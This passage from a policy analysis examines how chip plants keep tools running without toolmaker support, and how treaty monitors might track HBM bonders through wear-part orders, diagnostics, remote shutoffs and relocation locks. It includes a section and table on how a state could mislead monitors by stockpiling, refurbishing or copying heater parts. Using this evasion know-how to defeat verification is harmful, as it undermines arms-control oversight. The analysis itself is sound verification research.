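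Tom's Hardware's *China Chipmaker YMTC Spent $7 Billion to Overcome U.S. Sanctions*, which relays the Financial Times, says the company ran down its cash on both repairs and tools from other suppliers. The $7 billion matches the 50 billion yuan that shareholders had put into YMTC the year before and is not the cost of repairs. For Chinese chipmakers in general, OSW's *A siege broken?* (2024) concludes that stockpiles let production continue at higher cost and lower productivity. YMTC probably also had higher costs and lower productivity, though no public figure separates the cost of lost service from that of lost equipment sales.

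Expansion suffered more visibly than existing production. Caixin Global says the controls disrupted expansion. YMTC's third production phase, which would add 100,000 wafers a month, was due to start only at the end of 2026.

YMTC continued to introduce new products, though perhaps more slowly than it had hoped. It began mass-producing 232-layer memory in 2022, introduced a new version of its chip architecture in 2024, and by August 2026 was moving towards more than 300 layers. TrendForce had expected some competitors to approach 300 layers by 2024, which suggests a delay of perhaps two years if YMTC would otherwise have kept pace. Part of that delay must come from the ban on new equipment rather than the loss of service, since more layers generally require better etching and deposition tools.

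### What fails first

When a toolmaker leaves, a plant first loses help installing new tools. A large tool arrives in pieces, and the maker's engineers assemble it, connect its power and gases, and run test wafers until its results match those of the machines beside it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that YMTC might be unable to use newly bought tools.

Calibration errors are harder to notice, because the tools keep running while the share of good chips falls. Sensors drift, robot arms pick up their loads slightly off centre, and identical machines begin to give different results. Plant technicians can correct much of this if they have the maker's procedures and reference parts, and those who have watched the maker's engineers for years may need neither.

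Consumables run out at a more predictable rate. They include gases, seals and the parts of an etching chamber that the process wears away. A plant can stockpile many of them and buy some from firms other than the toolmaker.

Proprietary parts are harder to replace. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that YMTC was working with Chinese suppliers to copy components of its Lam machines. The parts it needed to replace included electrostatic chucks, the plates that hold a wafer in place by electric charge. One source warned that yields would gradually decline without replacement parts and maintenance. Circuit boards and power supplies may last for years and then fail without warning, so a plant cannot know which ones to stock.

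Software faults are the least predictable, because a controller can fail or lose its settings at any time. A fault the maker could fix in an afternoon might idle a machine for weeks if nobody at the plant has the diagnostic tools.

For parts that wear at a steady rate, simple arithmetic shows how much time a stockpile buys. Suppose a plant has $N$ identical machines, each machine uses up one copy of a part every $L$ months, and the plant holds $S$ spares when deliveries stop. All the machines can keep running for

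$$T = \frac{L \cdot S}{N}$$

months. After that they stop one by one as the installed parts wear out, and the last one stops $L$ months later. With 100 machines, a part that lasts a year and 50 spares, the plant runs normally for six months. Half the machines have stopped after twelve months and all of them after eighteen. Doubling the stock to 100 spares adds only six months.

Even if a local workshop's copy of a part lasts only half as long as the original, the plant can keep every machine running by changing the part twice as often. Predictions about unsupported tools therefore depend mostly on whether anyone besides the original supplier can make the part that wears out soonest.

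### The 2026 dispute over lithography and etching tools

This question came up again in April 2026, when members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese plants. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* sets out the arguments on both sides.

ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip plants to calibrate machines, replace parts and carry out preventive maintenance. Some experts therefore expect that without this help China's advanced lithography, deposition and etching tools would all be inoperable within a year. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a Washington advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, argues that it could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete "within a few years".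 This prediction is weaker as well as slower, because an obsolete machine may still run.

The first argument against the one-year estimate is that the toolmakers' engineers may stay in China. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit locally for their Chinese offices, and toolmakers commonly use subcontractors, which there would be Chinese firms. ChinaTalk expects these engineers to keep repairing the same machines, for higher pay, after their employers leave. ASML does send in some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere, and their skills would be harder to replace.

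Jinhua's foreign engineers left almost at once, which seems to contradict this. But Jinhua is a good precedent for plants that depend on visiting experts and a poor one for plants that local staff look after. The engineers who left had homes elsewhere, and a US official told the Financial Times that Taiwanese engineers appeared to fear the legal risk of working there. A Chinese engineer who lives in Wuhan is in a very different position.

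ChinaTalk acknowledges that parts are the harder problem. The lithography machines China can buy use excimer lasers as their light source, and these lasers need periodic replacement. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether the bill would stop them from supplying China, and a Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply the lasers instead. ChinaTalk also describes a widespread trade in unauthorised parts made from leaked designs.

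The one-year estimate looks too short for etching and deposition. YMTC was still relying on Lam's machines almost two years after Lam stopped supporting them, and Chinese firms now make tools of both types that come close to the leading ones. The estimate could be right for lithography, where ASML has never fully withdrawn from China's advanced plants and China has no equivalent machine. YMTC's record also comes from a partial withdrawal of foreign toolmakers, and losing the Dutch and Japanese firms as well would be harder to withstand.

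A plant could keep production almost unchanged by using locally hired engineers and unauthorised parts, while the toolmaker collected few or no new records for a monitor to use.

### From wafer tools to bonders

A TC bonder is simpler than an etcher or a lithography system. It has no corrosive plasma wearing away its interior and no excimer laser. It is also cheaper: a Hanmi machine cost an estimated $2 million in 2025, whereas an advanced lithography machine costs tens of millions. A competent workshop could probably copy some bonder parts, such as pick-up tools, fairly quickly. Heaters that keep their whole surface at the same temperature, and stages that position a chip to within a micrometre, would take longer.

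The layout of a packaging line also helps it keep running, because most bonders do the same job in parallel. If ten in a hundred fail, the line loses about a tenth of its bonding capacity, and the plant can strip those ten for parts to keep the other ninety going. In wafer fabrication, by contrast, each wafer passes through hundreds of steps, and a plant that loses all its working tools for one step cannot finish any chips.

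Hanmi, however, appears to have had one engineer at SK hynix for every two or three bonders, which suggests that the machines are harder to maintain than they are supposed to be. Some of those engineers were probably improving the process or preparing for HBM4 rather than preventing breakdowns. The service was also free, so SK hynix had little reason to do the work itself. Still, because errors compound with each layer, a plant could keep all its bonders running but make much less usable memory.

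Toolmakers' service revenue is an unreliable measure of this dependence. ChinaTalk reports that servicing tools in China provides as much as 25 percent of income at some allied firms, which suggests that customers there need a lot of help. But service revenue doesn't reflect dependence on a toolmaker that services machines free of charge, as Hanmi did. When a toolmaker does charge, the revenue may include upgrades that a plant could postpone for years.

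Maintenance schedules have a different weakness. They give the maker's recommended interval for changing a part, which a careful maker sets well before the part is likely to fail. A plant cut off from supplies would stretch the interval and accept more rejects. The schedule is therefore a reasonable guide to how often a well-supplied customer should order parts, but only a rough lower limit on how long a cut-off customer can manage without new ones.

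Used machines could supply extra capacity and spare parts. Older packaging equipment, such as wire bonders (which connect chips with fine metal wires), has long been traded second-hand. Most HBM bonders are newer, so probably few have reached the resale market yet.

That could change as memory makers buy upgraded bonders for HBM4. The machines they replace would suit plants making an older generation of HBM, which Chinese memory makers were reportedly expanding in 2025. A bonder is also easier to move than a lithography machine, and a buyer with experienced technicians might set it up without calling the maker. The toolmaker's records would then list the machine at its first owner's plant, possibly in another country. The toolmaker has no reliable way to learn about resales or scrapping, so a monitor could reduce this problem by requiring owners to report both.

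A bonder usually becomes obsolete when a new product has thinner chips or finer connections than it can handle. This would not limit a state content to keep making the older product. Physical wear is unlikely to decide how long a bonder stays in use either, because owners can replace the parts that wear, and a frame or a motor can outlast several generations of memory.

### How long a bonding line could run

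Neither Chinese case gives a measured lifetime for a bonder. A reasonable estimate is that half the bonders on a working HBM line with experienced technicians would have stopped after six months to about four years, with no firm upper limit. The estimate is six months if the part that wears out soonest lasts a year, the plant has almost no spares, and nobody can copy the part. It is about four years if copied parts and former service engineers work as well for bonders as substitutes appear to have worked for YMTC's tools. Confidence in this range is low, and the evidence does not support a narrower one.

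The longer times in the range seem more likely for a state that expects to lose its suppliers. YMTC had only days or weeks for its last purchases, whereas a government planning to break an AI agreement could stockpile for years and hire the engineers in advance. Bonders are also simpler than most of the machines YMTC kept running. But yield could fall long before the machines stop, and a plant that switched to taller stacks without the toolmaker's help would probably have trouble within weeks.

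A line that the toolmaker has not finished installing is much more vulnerable. Jinhua never got the second line that ASML had been working on, and an inexperienced packaging plant could likewise be left with bonders that nobody can bring up to an acceptable yield. Confidence in this is moderate. The dependence is easy to explain and the Jinhua evidence is direct, but a plant could escape the dependence by hiring people who had installed the same model elsewhere.

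A monitor that relied on service records should therefore register each bonder when the maker installs it and keep counting it as working capacity for years after the last service visit, unless an inspector has seen it scrapped.

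## Wear parts of the bond head as a record of use

A register of installed bonders shows a monitor how many machines there are, but not how much they are used. Orders for wear parts might show this. If a part lasts for a known number of bonds, multiplying that number by the parts ordered in a year gives the number of bonds made that year. But outsiders know few of these lifetimes, and a plant has several easy ways to make its orders differ from its use.

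### What wears out

Wear begins at the ejector needles, which push the chip up off its tape before it reaches the bond head. Their tips blunt or bend, and a bad needle can crack a thin chip. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the specification for a Dutch TC bonder, lists optional inspection of the needles, the cap around them and the pick-up tool. Customers who buy this option presumably change those parts when they look worn, however many times they have been used. Some ejectors for very thin chips use sliding plates instead, so a plant may order no needles.

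The pick-up tool touches every chip. Its face wears down, and dust or adhesive blocks its vacuum holes. In the Besi machine, an arm lifts the chip, turns it over and passes it to the bond head, where a bond tool, a flat plate with vacuum holes, holds it during bonding. Besi specifies that the bond tool must be flat to within a micrometre, so a scratch or a speck of dried flux could make it need replacing.

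The heater sits behind the bond tool. *Bond heads for thermocompression bonders* (Wasserman and Schmidt-Lange, 2016), a Kulicke & Soffa patent, describes a head with a tool, a heater and a chamber for cooling fluid next to the heater. The heater is usually a ceramic plate with a metal track inside. Engineers call it a pulse heater when it heats and cools for each bond. The track and the ceramic expand by slightly different amounts, so small cracks can grow with every pulse until the track breaks or the plate heats unevenly.

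The choice of ceramic affects how soon that happens. Lin, a scientist at the American heater maker Watlow, modelled several materials in *Advanced Ceramic Heaters*. Alumina, a common and cheap ceramic, came under about three times as much stress as aluminium nitride at the same heating power. Aluminium nitride also conducts heat well, and the temperature across the modelled plate's surface varied by 1.1 °C, compared with 7.4 °C for silicon nitride.

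Cooling takes longer than heating and often limits the speed of the machine. In Lin's model, a heater without active cooling took more than 250 seconds to fall from 400 °C to 50 °C. Blown air cut this to about 55 seconds, and a water-cooled block cut it to 8.7. Korean researchers are still working on faster cooling for HBM. In *HBM 제작용 TC 본딩 히터의 채널 형상에 따른 하이브리드 히트싱크의 냉각 성능*, 고, 김 and colleagues (2025) simulated three shapes of cooling channel, and only a zigzag channel angled at 30 degrees cooled the heater to 100 °C within ten seconds. Hoses, seals and channels wear or foul, but age and water quality probably matter as much as the number of bonds, so the condition of these parts is a poor measure of use.

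The electrical contacts that feed the heater are more promising, because they carry a heavy current at every pulse. Besi advertises a special contact mechanism and an improved contact material, which suggests that contacts have been a weak point. Force and position sensors are the least useful to a monitor. They drift and need recalibration, but they don't wear with each chip, and a plant might replace only a handful a year.

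The plastic film used in film-assisted bonding could be a better record of use than any of these. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's page, lists the technique among the features of some Hanmi bonders. A thin film runs between the head and the chip to keep adhesive off the tool, and the machine winds it on to a clean stretch for the next press. If the film advances 20 millimetres each time (an assumed figure), a machine making 1,000 bonds an hour at 70 percent running time uses about 123 kilometres a year. A monitor would not have to guess how long the film lasts, because the advance is a machine setting. But many firms can make plastic film, and a process without adhesive between the layers has less need of it.

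### Who supplies the parts

Japanese firms have long dominated the supply of pulse heaters for TC bonders. Asia Business Daily's *Mico Expected to Grow Through Localization of Key TC Bonding Components*, which relays a January 2026 analysis by GL Research, reports that the Korean firm Mico can now make them too, for both the bond head and the heated stage below it. GL Research expects Mico to win more orders because Mico has already supplied equipment makers in Korea and abroad and packaging contractors in Greater China. It is unclear whether those contractors bought bonder heaters or other ceramic parts. If they bought heaters, they already have a supplier whose sales the bonder's maker cannot see.

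Mico's ceramics subsidiary makes a range of chip equipment parts that Korea used to import, according to SEMI's *MiCoCeramics Ltd*. The Japanese supplier Kyocera makes silicon nitride heaters for flip-chip bonders, machines that place chips face down. Kyocera's *Energy Conversion Devices* shows that the same product family includes glow plugs for diesel engines and igniters for household gas furnaces. A customs form that described the goods as "ceramic heaters" would therefore be almost useless to a monitor.

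Buyers can also find pulse heaters on the open market. SEMIXICON (2026) advertises aluminium nitride heaters with internal air cooling, vacuum handling for the chip and a heating rate of up to 200 °C a second, the same rate Besi gives for its bonder. CERAMERIC's *SEMIXICON Aluminum Nitride (AlN) Pulse Heater* offers the brand's heater, with a built-in temperature sensor, for flip-chip assembly and wafer bonding. These are sales pitches, and neither seller shows that its heater fits an HBM bonder or holds its temperature evenly enough for a twelve-layer stack.

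Pick-up tools and ejector needles are even more ordinary. Specialists such as Singapore's Micro-Mechanics and Switzerland's Small Precision Tools make them for many brands of chip-placing machines.

### From heaters to bonds and back

As in the earlier formula, $r$ is a bonder's hourly rate and $h$ its running hours in a year. If one part lasts $\ell$ bonds, the machine uses

$$P = \frac{r \cdot h}{\ell}$$

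parts a year. A monitor that knows $P$ from order records can turn this round and estimate the year's bonds as $P \cdot \ell$.

Two of the three inputs have published figures. Besi rates its machine at up to 1,000 chips an hour from two bond heads. Lin reports that Watlow cycled aluminium nitride heaters between 100 °C and 700 °C and found a mean life of about 460,000 cycles. The third input, running time, has to be assumed, because Besi's uptime of more than 95 percent is the share of the year in which the machine could work, and real production lines also wait for chips, change products and stop for lack of orders. At an assumed 70 percent, a bonder runs for 6,132 hours a year.

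That gives about 6.1 million bonds and 13 heaters a year. Each head makes half the bonds, so each would need a new heater about every eight weeks. The lifetimes of the pick-up tool and the ejector needles are also assumptions. If a tool lasts 300,000 picks and a set of needles lasts a million, the same bonder uses about 20 tools and six sets of needles a year.

A plant that has declared ten such bonders should order about 133 heaters a year. If the supplier's records list 267, and each heater lasts 460,000 bonds, the plant has bought enough for 123 million bonds, twice the 61 million expected. Even running 95 percent of the time, ten bonders could make only 83 million. On this arithmetic, the plant has undeclared machines or is buying heaters for something other than immediate use.

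The result depends heavily on the machine. SEMES rates its Tronix-T bonder at up to 6,000 chips an hour, according to *HBM 쌓고 보이지 않는 먼지까지 잡는다…K반도체 장비 총출동* (권, 2026). At that rate and the same running time, it would make 36.8 million bonds a year and, at one heating cycle per bond, use up 80 heaters.

The Tronix-T probably doesn't use one cycle per bond. A rate of 6,000 an hour allows 0.6 seconds per chip, and a head that cools at Besi's 100 °C a second needs 1.5 seconds to fall from 250 °C to 100 °C. The machine must therefore have several heads working at once, heat several chips together, or keep its head hot, unless the rating leaves out part of the bonding cycle. *Thermocompression bonding apparatus and method* (Nootens, Bachelder and colleagues, 2016) describes a ceramic plate with many separately powered heating elements for joining chips to an interposer, which shows that a heater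 doesn't have to serve one chip at a time. If the SEMES machine bonds four chips per pulse, it needs only 20 heaters for the same output. A monitor would need a separate conversion factor for every model of bonder, and perhaps for every bonding process on that model.

### How far to trust the lifetime

The figure of 460,000 cycles is an old laboratory result. A closely related article, *Advanced Ceramic Heaters Improve IC Packaging and System Performance* (2007), appeared years before anyone made HBM. It gives a typical bonding cycle of 7 to 15 seconds, the same range that *High productivity thermo compression flip chip bonding* later reported for machines then on the market. The later paper presented a head that heats at more than 200 °C a second and cools at more than 100 °C a second. Faster temperature changes put more stress on a ceramic, so a modern heater might fail sooner than Watlow's.

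However, the temperature range in the test suggests that heaters would last longer in a bonder. Watlow's heaters went through a swing of 600 °C, while a bonder joining chips with ordinary solder might need a swing of about 300 °C. Engineers often model fatigue by assuming that life falls as a power of the temperature swing. With an assumed exponent of 2, halving the swing makes the heater last four times as long, or 1.8 million cycles. With an assumed exponent of 4, it lasts 7.4 million cycles, and the Besi machine would wear out less than one heater a year. Something else, such as a scratched surface or a burnt contact, would probably have made the heater unusable before then.

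One bonder could be expected to use 13 heaters a year or fewer than one, depending on a property that only the heater maker, the toolmaker and the plant are likely to know. The figure of 460,000 is adequate for a worked example, but it is too uncertain to support an accusation.

Even a much smaller error would mislead the monitor. If the heaters in the ten-bonder plant last 230,000 bonds, the plant needs 267 a year for its declared machines alone, and a monitor that assumed 460,000 would wrongly infer a second line. If they last 920,000, a plant with twenty bonders orders 133 heaters a year and appears to have only the ten it declared. A twofold error in lifetime produces a twofold error in the estimated number of bonds, and collecting more orders does not reduce it.

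Random variation matters less. If heaters fail independently at a steady average rate, a bonder that uses 13 a year on average will often use anywhere from 9 to 17. A hundred such bonders would use 1,333, give or take about 37. Parts orders are therefore useful for monitoring large fleets, but a monitor can learn little from them about a single machine.

Maintenance habits can weaken the link between heater orders and use. A plant that replaces all its heaters at each quarterly shutdown buys the same number whether it has run at full speed or half speed. Its orders then show how many machines are in service, which is useful, but not how many bonds those machines have made.

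The best remedy is to measure lifetimes at a plant that cooperates. An inspector could compare the number of heaters it throws away with the cycle counts in the machines' software, separately for each model and process. Doing this every year might reduce the uncertainty to 20 or 30 percent, though that range is a guess. It would cost little, since the plant already keeps both records. But the measured lifetime would apply to another plant only if that plant ran its heaters about as hot and replaced them about as readily.

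### What a plant can do to its orders

A plant can mislead a monitor without changing how long its heaters last, by changing where or when it gets them. The table shows the effect of each change separately for the ten-bonder plant, which makes 61 million bonds a year. In every case, the monitor assumes that a heater lasts 460,000 bonds and that every heater it sees is for immediate use on HBM.

| Change at the plant | Heaters in the year's orders | Bonds the monitor infers |
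|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 61 million |
| Heaters last half as long | 267 | 123 million |
| Heaters last twice as long | 67 | 31 million |
| Plant adds a one-year stock | 267 | 123 million |
| Plant lives off a one-year stock | 0 | 0 |
| Plant refurbishes half its heaters once, for 80 percent of a new life | 95 | 44 million |
| Copied heaters make 40 percent of the bonds | 80 | 37 million |
| A quarter of the heaters go to bonders for other products | 178 | 82 million |

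The simplest and cheapest way to evade this check is to stockpile heaters. The test heaters that Lin describes measured 55 by 10 by 1.5 millimetres, so a year's supply for ten bonders would take up about 110 cubic centimetres, less than a coffee mug holds. The ceramic doesn't degrade in storage. A state could therefore buy the stock before an agreement took effect and monitors began counting orders, then run an undeclared line for a year without ordering more.

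The error from a plant's stock of parts shrinks over longer periods but does not disappear. If the plant adds or uses up one year's supply, the monitor's estimate is wrong by a third over three years and by a fifth over five. A treaty monitor would want to know about an undeclared line much sooner than that.

A monitor could ask for a return scheme, in which the supplier ships a new heater only when the customer hands back a worn one. Car-parts dealers do this with starter motors and brake calipers, for commercial reasons. The scheme would stop a plant from adding to its stock of heaters, and a laboratory could check whether the returned ones had really worn out. It would not cover heaters bought before it began, and a customer worried about secrecy might object to returning a part that carries traces of its process.

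Comparing orders for several parts also helps. Every bond uses the pick-up tool, the bond tool, the heater and its contacts, so orders for all of them should rise and fall roughly together. A plant that had stockpiled only heaters would keep ordering tools and contacts but no heaters. To look normal, it would need matching stocks of every part that wears. A well-prepared state could manage this without much difficulty, but it could also easily make a mistake.

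Tools are easier to refurbish than heaters. A workshop can polish a worn tool flat and clean out its vacuum holes, but it cannot easily repair a broken track inside a heater's solid ceramic plate. If the toolmaker does the work, it still has a record of the part, but if a plant polishes its own tools, there is no record outside the plant.

Copies are harder to judge because the evidence for a trade in compatible parts comes from simpler equipment. Technoalpha's *Pulse heat heater chip and heater tool*, a Japanese distributor's page, offers American-made heater tools that work with Japan Avionics power supplies, and advertises them as a way to spend less on consumables. HBM bonders need much more even heating, but a heater made of a different material could meet that standard. Besi allows a variation of ±5 °C, and the 7.4 °C spread that Lin modelled for silicon nitride would fit within that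 range, though the two figures come from different conditions. A poor copy in alumina would crack sooner, and the plant would use more of them. None of these copies would appear in the toolmaker's records, however many the plant broke.

Several of these changes can combine. If half the heaters are refurbished and copies make 40 percent of the bonds, the supplier's records would reflect only 43 percent of the true use, assuming the two effects are independent, and 23 bonders would look like ten. Most of the changes a cheating plant would choose lower its orders, so a suspiciously high count deserves more attention than a reassuringly low one.

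### Parts for other products

TC bonders do more than stack HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* notes that most of Intel's packaging technologies also use thermocompression bonding, and DKSH attributes demand for the machines to both HBM and DDR5, the memory in ordinary computers and servers. So a heater order does not show which of these products the customer makes.

Two market estimates suggest that about two-fifths of spending on TC bonders goes to products other than HBM. ASMPT's *Annual Report 2025* puts the whole TC bonder market at about $760 million in 2025, and the TechInsights figures from Asia Business Daily work out at some $460 million a year for HBM bonders. The two firms used different methods, so the true share could be well above or below that. Some of the other spending also serves AI, since ASMPT's total includes bonders for advanced processors.

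The bond tool is better evidence of what a plant makes than the heater is, because its face is roughly the size of the chip it holds. Memory makers change the size of their chips from one generation of HBM to the next, and Hanmi's planned Wide TC Bonder is meant for larger chips, according to 권. A plant that orders tools in the dimensions of a current HBM chip is probably making that memory, and would need to explain the order if it had declared only ordinary processors. The tool's size cannot distinguish HBM from another chip of the same length and width, but few other products are likely to match both.

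### One seller or many

If only the toolmaker sells a part, its sales records cover nearly every replacement. This is probably true of tool holders, control boards and bond-head assemblies built to one firm's design. Most of these parts rarely fail, so orders for them show that a machine is still in service but not much about how heavily it is used. Generic parts such as pick-up tools wear quickly enough to track use, but plants can buy them from other firms, which don't know the bonder's serial number.

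Heaters fall somewhere between, depending on how the toolmaker supplies them. Most customers will buy a heater from the toolmaker if it comes as a sealed unit with the toolmaker's own connector and calibration data, but a ceramics firm can sell them a bare plate directly. A toolmaker could protect its sales by putting an identity chip in each heater for the bonder to check, as printer makers do with ink cartridges. The chip would make copying harder and improve the records. Customers would resent it, and those who feared being cut off would have another reason to buy bonders elsewhere.

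Alternatively, the monitor could collect reports from the heater makers as well, mainly in Japan and Korea. This would catch sales that bypass the toolmaker, but the monitor would have to avoid counting the same heater twice. If a ceramics firm ships a thousand heaters to Hanmi, only Hanmi can tell how many are for new machines and how many are spare parts. Only heaters sold directly to packaging plants would add to the count, and the ceramics firm may not know which machine they are for.

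### Why revenue is too coarse

Toolmakers already publish some sales figures, which a monitor might hope to use without having to request data. For example, DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hanmi* reports that Hanmi's subsidiary in Taiwan took in 76 percent as much revenue in the first quarter of 2025 as in all of 2024, or about three times the 2024 quarterly average, and links the growth to demand for maintenance and components.

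The revenue could have tripled without Taiwanese bonders working three times as hard. For example, it would triple if the number of machines under service doubled, prices rose by 25 percent and each machine used 20 percent more parts. These numbers are invented, but each is plausible. New bonders need setting up and usually come with a first set of spares. DIGITIMES reports that about half of Hanmi's sales in the first half of 2025 went to Taiwan, and The Asia Business Daily reported in July that Micron, which makes HBM there, was buying bonders in large numbers that year. Hanmi also sells machines that cut, clean and sort finished chips, and the same total could include their blades and spares.

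Company-wide figures are even less useful. ASMPT reports $532.1 million of revenue from advanced packaging in 2025 and says that its TC bonder revenue grew by about 146 percent. A monitor could not tell from either number how many heaters the company sold. Hanmi's revenue for 2025 was 576.7 billion won, according to 이, or roughly $400 million. An undeclared line of ten bonders that used 133 heaters at an assumed $1,000 each would add about three hundredths of one percent to that revenue. At ten times the price, it would add about three tenths of one percent, which would still be too little to notice.

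A sharp rise in a subsidiary's service revenue can at most help a monitor decide which country to ask about next. To estimate how many bonds were made, the monitor needs the individual orders, with part number, quantity, date and delivery address, and ideally the machine's serial number. Hanmi Taiwan presumably has most of this already, since it needs it to ship and bill the orders.

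## Remote diagnostics, software licences and motion locks

A bonder's controller can count the bonds the machine makes, and a monitor who could read that count would not have to infer it from heater orders. But packaging toolmakers see only some of what their machines record, usually because the customer has admitted an engineer or sent a file. Two other kinds of toolmaker have kept more control over their machines after sale. ASML can reportedly switch off its most advanced lithography machines remotely, and Japanese machine-tool builders sell machines that lock when moved.

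### What a bonder records

Besi's TC bonder traces process variables during bonding, and the customer can set limits for any of them. If the temperature goes outside its limits, for example, the machine stops and raises an alarm. Optional software tracks individual chips and production lots. Besi's *Ready for Industry 4.0*, a brochure covering its wider range, lists chips per hour, average time between failures and the tracing of consumables and tools, though the features vary by product.

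The machine also uses a recipe, the set of instructions for making a product. On this bonder, a recipe can give each layer of a stack its own bonding profile, so anybody who reads it may learn how many layers the plant is stacking and how it bonds them. Besi separates recipe settings from machine settings so that a customer can move a recipe from one bonder to another, but a thief could also move a stolen recipe this way.

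Besides $r$ and $h$, these records would often give a monitor $n$, the number of memory chips in a stack.

### From the bonder to the factory's computer

Chip plants connect their machines to a central computer, the host, through a family of standards called SECS/GEM. According to SEMI, which publishes the standards, SECS-II has defined the content of messages between machine and host since the 1980s. GEM, from the 1990s, sets out how a typical machine should use those messages, and HSMS carries them over a TCP/IP network.

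When a bonder finishes a chip, it can send the host an event message with a report that might contain the chip's identity, the peak temperature and a running total of placements. The host acknowledges the message and stores the data. Alarms use a separate message type. The host can also send the bonder a recipe or a command.

The plant decides how much data its machines report. According to PDF Solutions' *SEMI E30*, a guide from a chip-industry software company, the plant's host computer determines which data to collect and how often. If the plant's staff never ask for the placement count, the bonder need not report it. A GEM machine also communicates with only one host, as Cimetrix's *SECS/GEM Terminology* explains, so a toolmaker cannot simply connect as a second one.

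The host's records would give a monitor the most information, but they would also be the easiest for a dishonest plant to edit, because the plant owns the computer that stores them.

### What reaches the toolmaker

Engineers probably carry much of the data that leaves the plant. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* lists service laptops, logs and remote access tools among the things now surrounding a chip-making machine. Besi's bonder can transfer files over a network or to a USB drive. An engineer called to a fault can copy the log, find the cause and send the file to the designers, if the plant's security staff agree.

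Some toolmakers collect data on a schedule. ASMPT's laser-dicing unit says its machines' software records all events and that it collects this data monthly, in confidence, to improve its designs. On request, it also uses the data to advise the customer. Kulicke & Soffa's surface-mount machines, which place components on circuit boards, send data to a central server every day and let service engineers operate them remotely, according to *Remote Assistant*, a page by Sioux, the Dutch firm that wrote the software. Sioux says this halved visits to customers' sites, so a monitor would lose whatever engineers would have seen on the other half.

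A connected machine does not necessarily send data to its maker. Kulicke & Soffa (2022) announced more than 20,000 new equipment connections in five years when it launched KNeXt, its software for managing fleets of machines. But KNeXt works within the customer's network, and the announcement does not mention data going back to Kulicke & Soffa.

Besi advertises remote support and VNC, a common program that lets an engineer see a distant machine's screen and operate it by mouse and keyboard. Plants can also route toolmakers' remote sessions through a shared private network such as secureWISE. PDF Solutions says toolmakers' engineers can use secureWISE to monitor, diagnose and control their machines. The customer can end the session at any time.

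There is no good figure for how many plants keep their tools offline. Hagiwara Solutions' *Current Security Challenges in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Effective Countermeasures* says that many production environments remain air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) or rely on standalone systems. Hagiwara sells security products and gives no numbers. An old I-Connect007 article cites a survey of machine makers, both inside and outside the chip industry, in which about a third used remote diagnostics. Security worries had limited its use, even though an idle tool could cost a chip plant about $1 million a day.

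The safest assumption for an HBM line is that the toolmaker gets detailed logs when something breaks and little data at other times. Confidence is moderate for Hanmi, which has large resident teams, and low for the other toolmakers.

### ASML's remote shutoff

In a May 2024 story that TechCentral carried in full, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that ASML could remotely disable its EUV lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reassured Dutch government officials that it could do this when they met to discuss the threat. The sources described the shutoff as part of the regular servicing and updating of the machines. ASML, its customer TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

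Nobody has publicly explained how the shutoff works or reported a case of its use. It is also unclear whether the shutoff would work on a machine that had already lost its connection. The same sources said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so a remote command might only stop them sooner. A bonder would probably run much longer without its maker's support, so a remote shutoff would make more difference.

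ASML's connection to its machines came up again in 2026, this time as a source of information. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML responded by circulating a document among officials in Washington. In the document, as summarised in TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. It also wrote that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

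This is very close to what a treaty monitor would want from a toolmaker, but the officials who received it were not persuaded. They said ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, which ASML denied. They offered no documents and did not claim to have proof of a working machine. A monitor would face the same difficulty with any count that relies on the toolmaker's word, especially if the toolmaker came from a rival state.

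Inspections could test such a count, but they work better for bonders than for EUV machines. If one of ASML's 340 machines were missing, inspectors checking 34 at random would have a one in ten chance of discovering the loss. A single bonder matters much less, and if a tenth of a large bonder fleet were not at their registered locations, inspectors checking 30 at random would find at least one missing about 96 percent of the time.

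HBM bonders sell for an estimated $2 million each, which puts sales at only about 230 machines a year. But an EUV machine sells for more than €200 million, which pays for far more supervision by its maker.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

Machine tools cut metal to shape, and the most precise can make parts for nuclear weapons programmes. Japan therefore controls their export, and buyers sign pledges about their use and resale. A relocation detector helps enforce those pledges. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, 2024) reproduces a warning plate stating that the machine will not operate after a move or an unusually strong vibration. The owner has to contact the supplier before moving it.

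Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out conditions for the relocation detector in a 2010 notice. The maker must guarantee that the device detects a move to another factory, building or even floor, and then disables the machine. The maker keeps the password. Before giving it to a customer, the maker must get the exporter's consent, and the exporter must check that the customer has kept its pledge about the machine's use.

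DMG MORI, a large Japanese-German builder, also uses satellite positioning. According to the company's *Export Control*, staff register the site's coordinates and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a second reading on site, and the machine stays locked unless the two sets of coordinates match. This produces a dated record of the machine's location, confirmed in person by a named employee, which a monitor would want.

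METI encouraged the devices mainly by reducing paperwork. Under the 2010 notice, the owner of a machine with a detector could move it within the same country without the exporter's prior consent, as long as ownership and the right of use did not change. In 2014 METI allowed exporters to ship controlled machines with detectors to dealers in China and India before there was a final buyer. In 2025 it announced that machine tools with detectors would qualify for a type of bulk export licence for some destinations. A state that wanted counters in bonders could offer toolmakers similar reductions in paperwork in return for installing them.

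The 2014 change also made detectors compulsory for dealer stock in countries where they had not been required before. In a 2015 letter, the Center for Information on Security Trade Controls (CISTEC), a Japanese industry body, asked METI to exempt seven of these countries, including Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Its members said the detectors made small lathes uncompetitive on price. Because only certain people could enter the password, firms without a local service network had to send someone from Japan.

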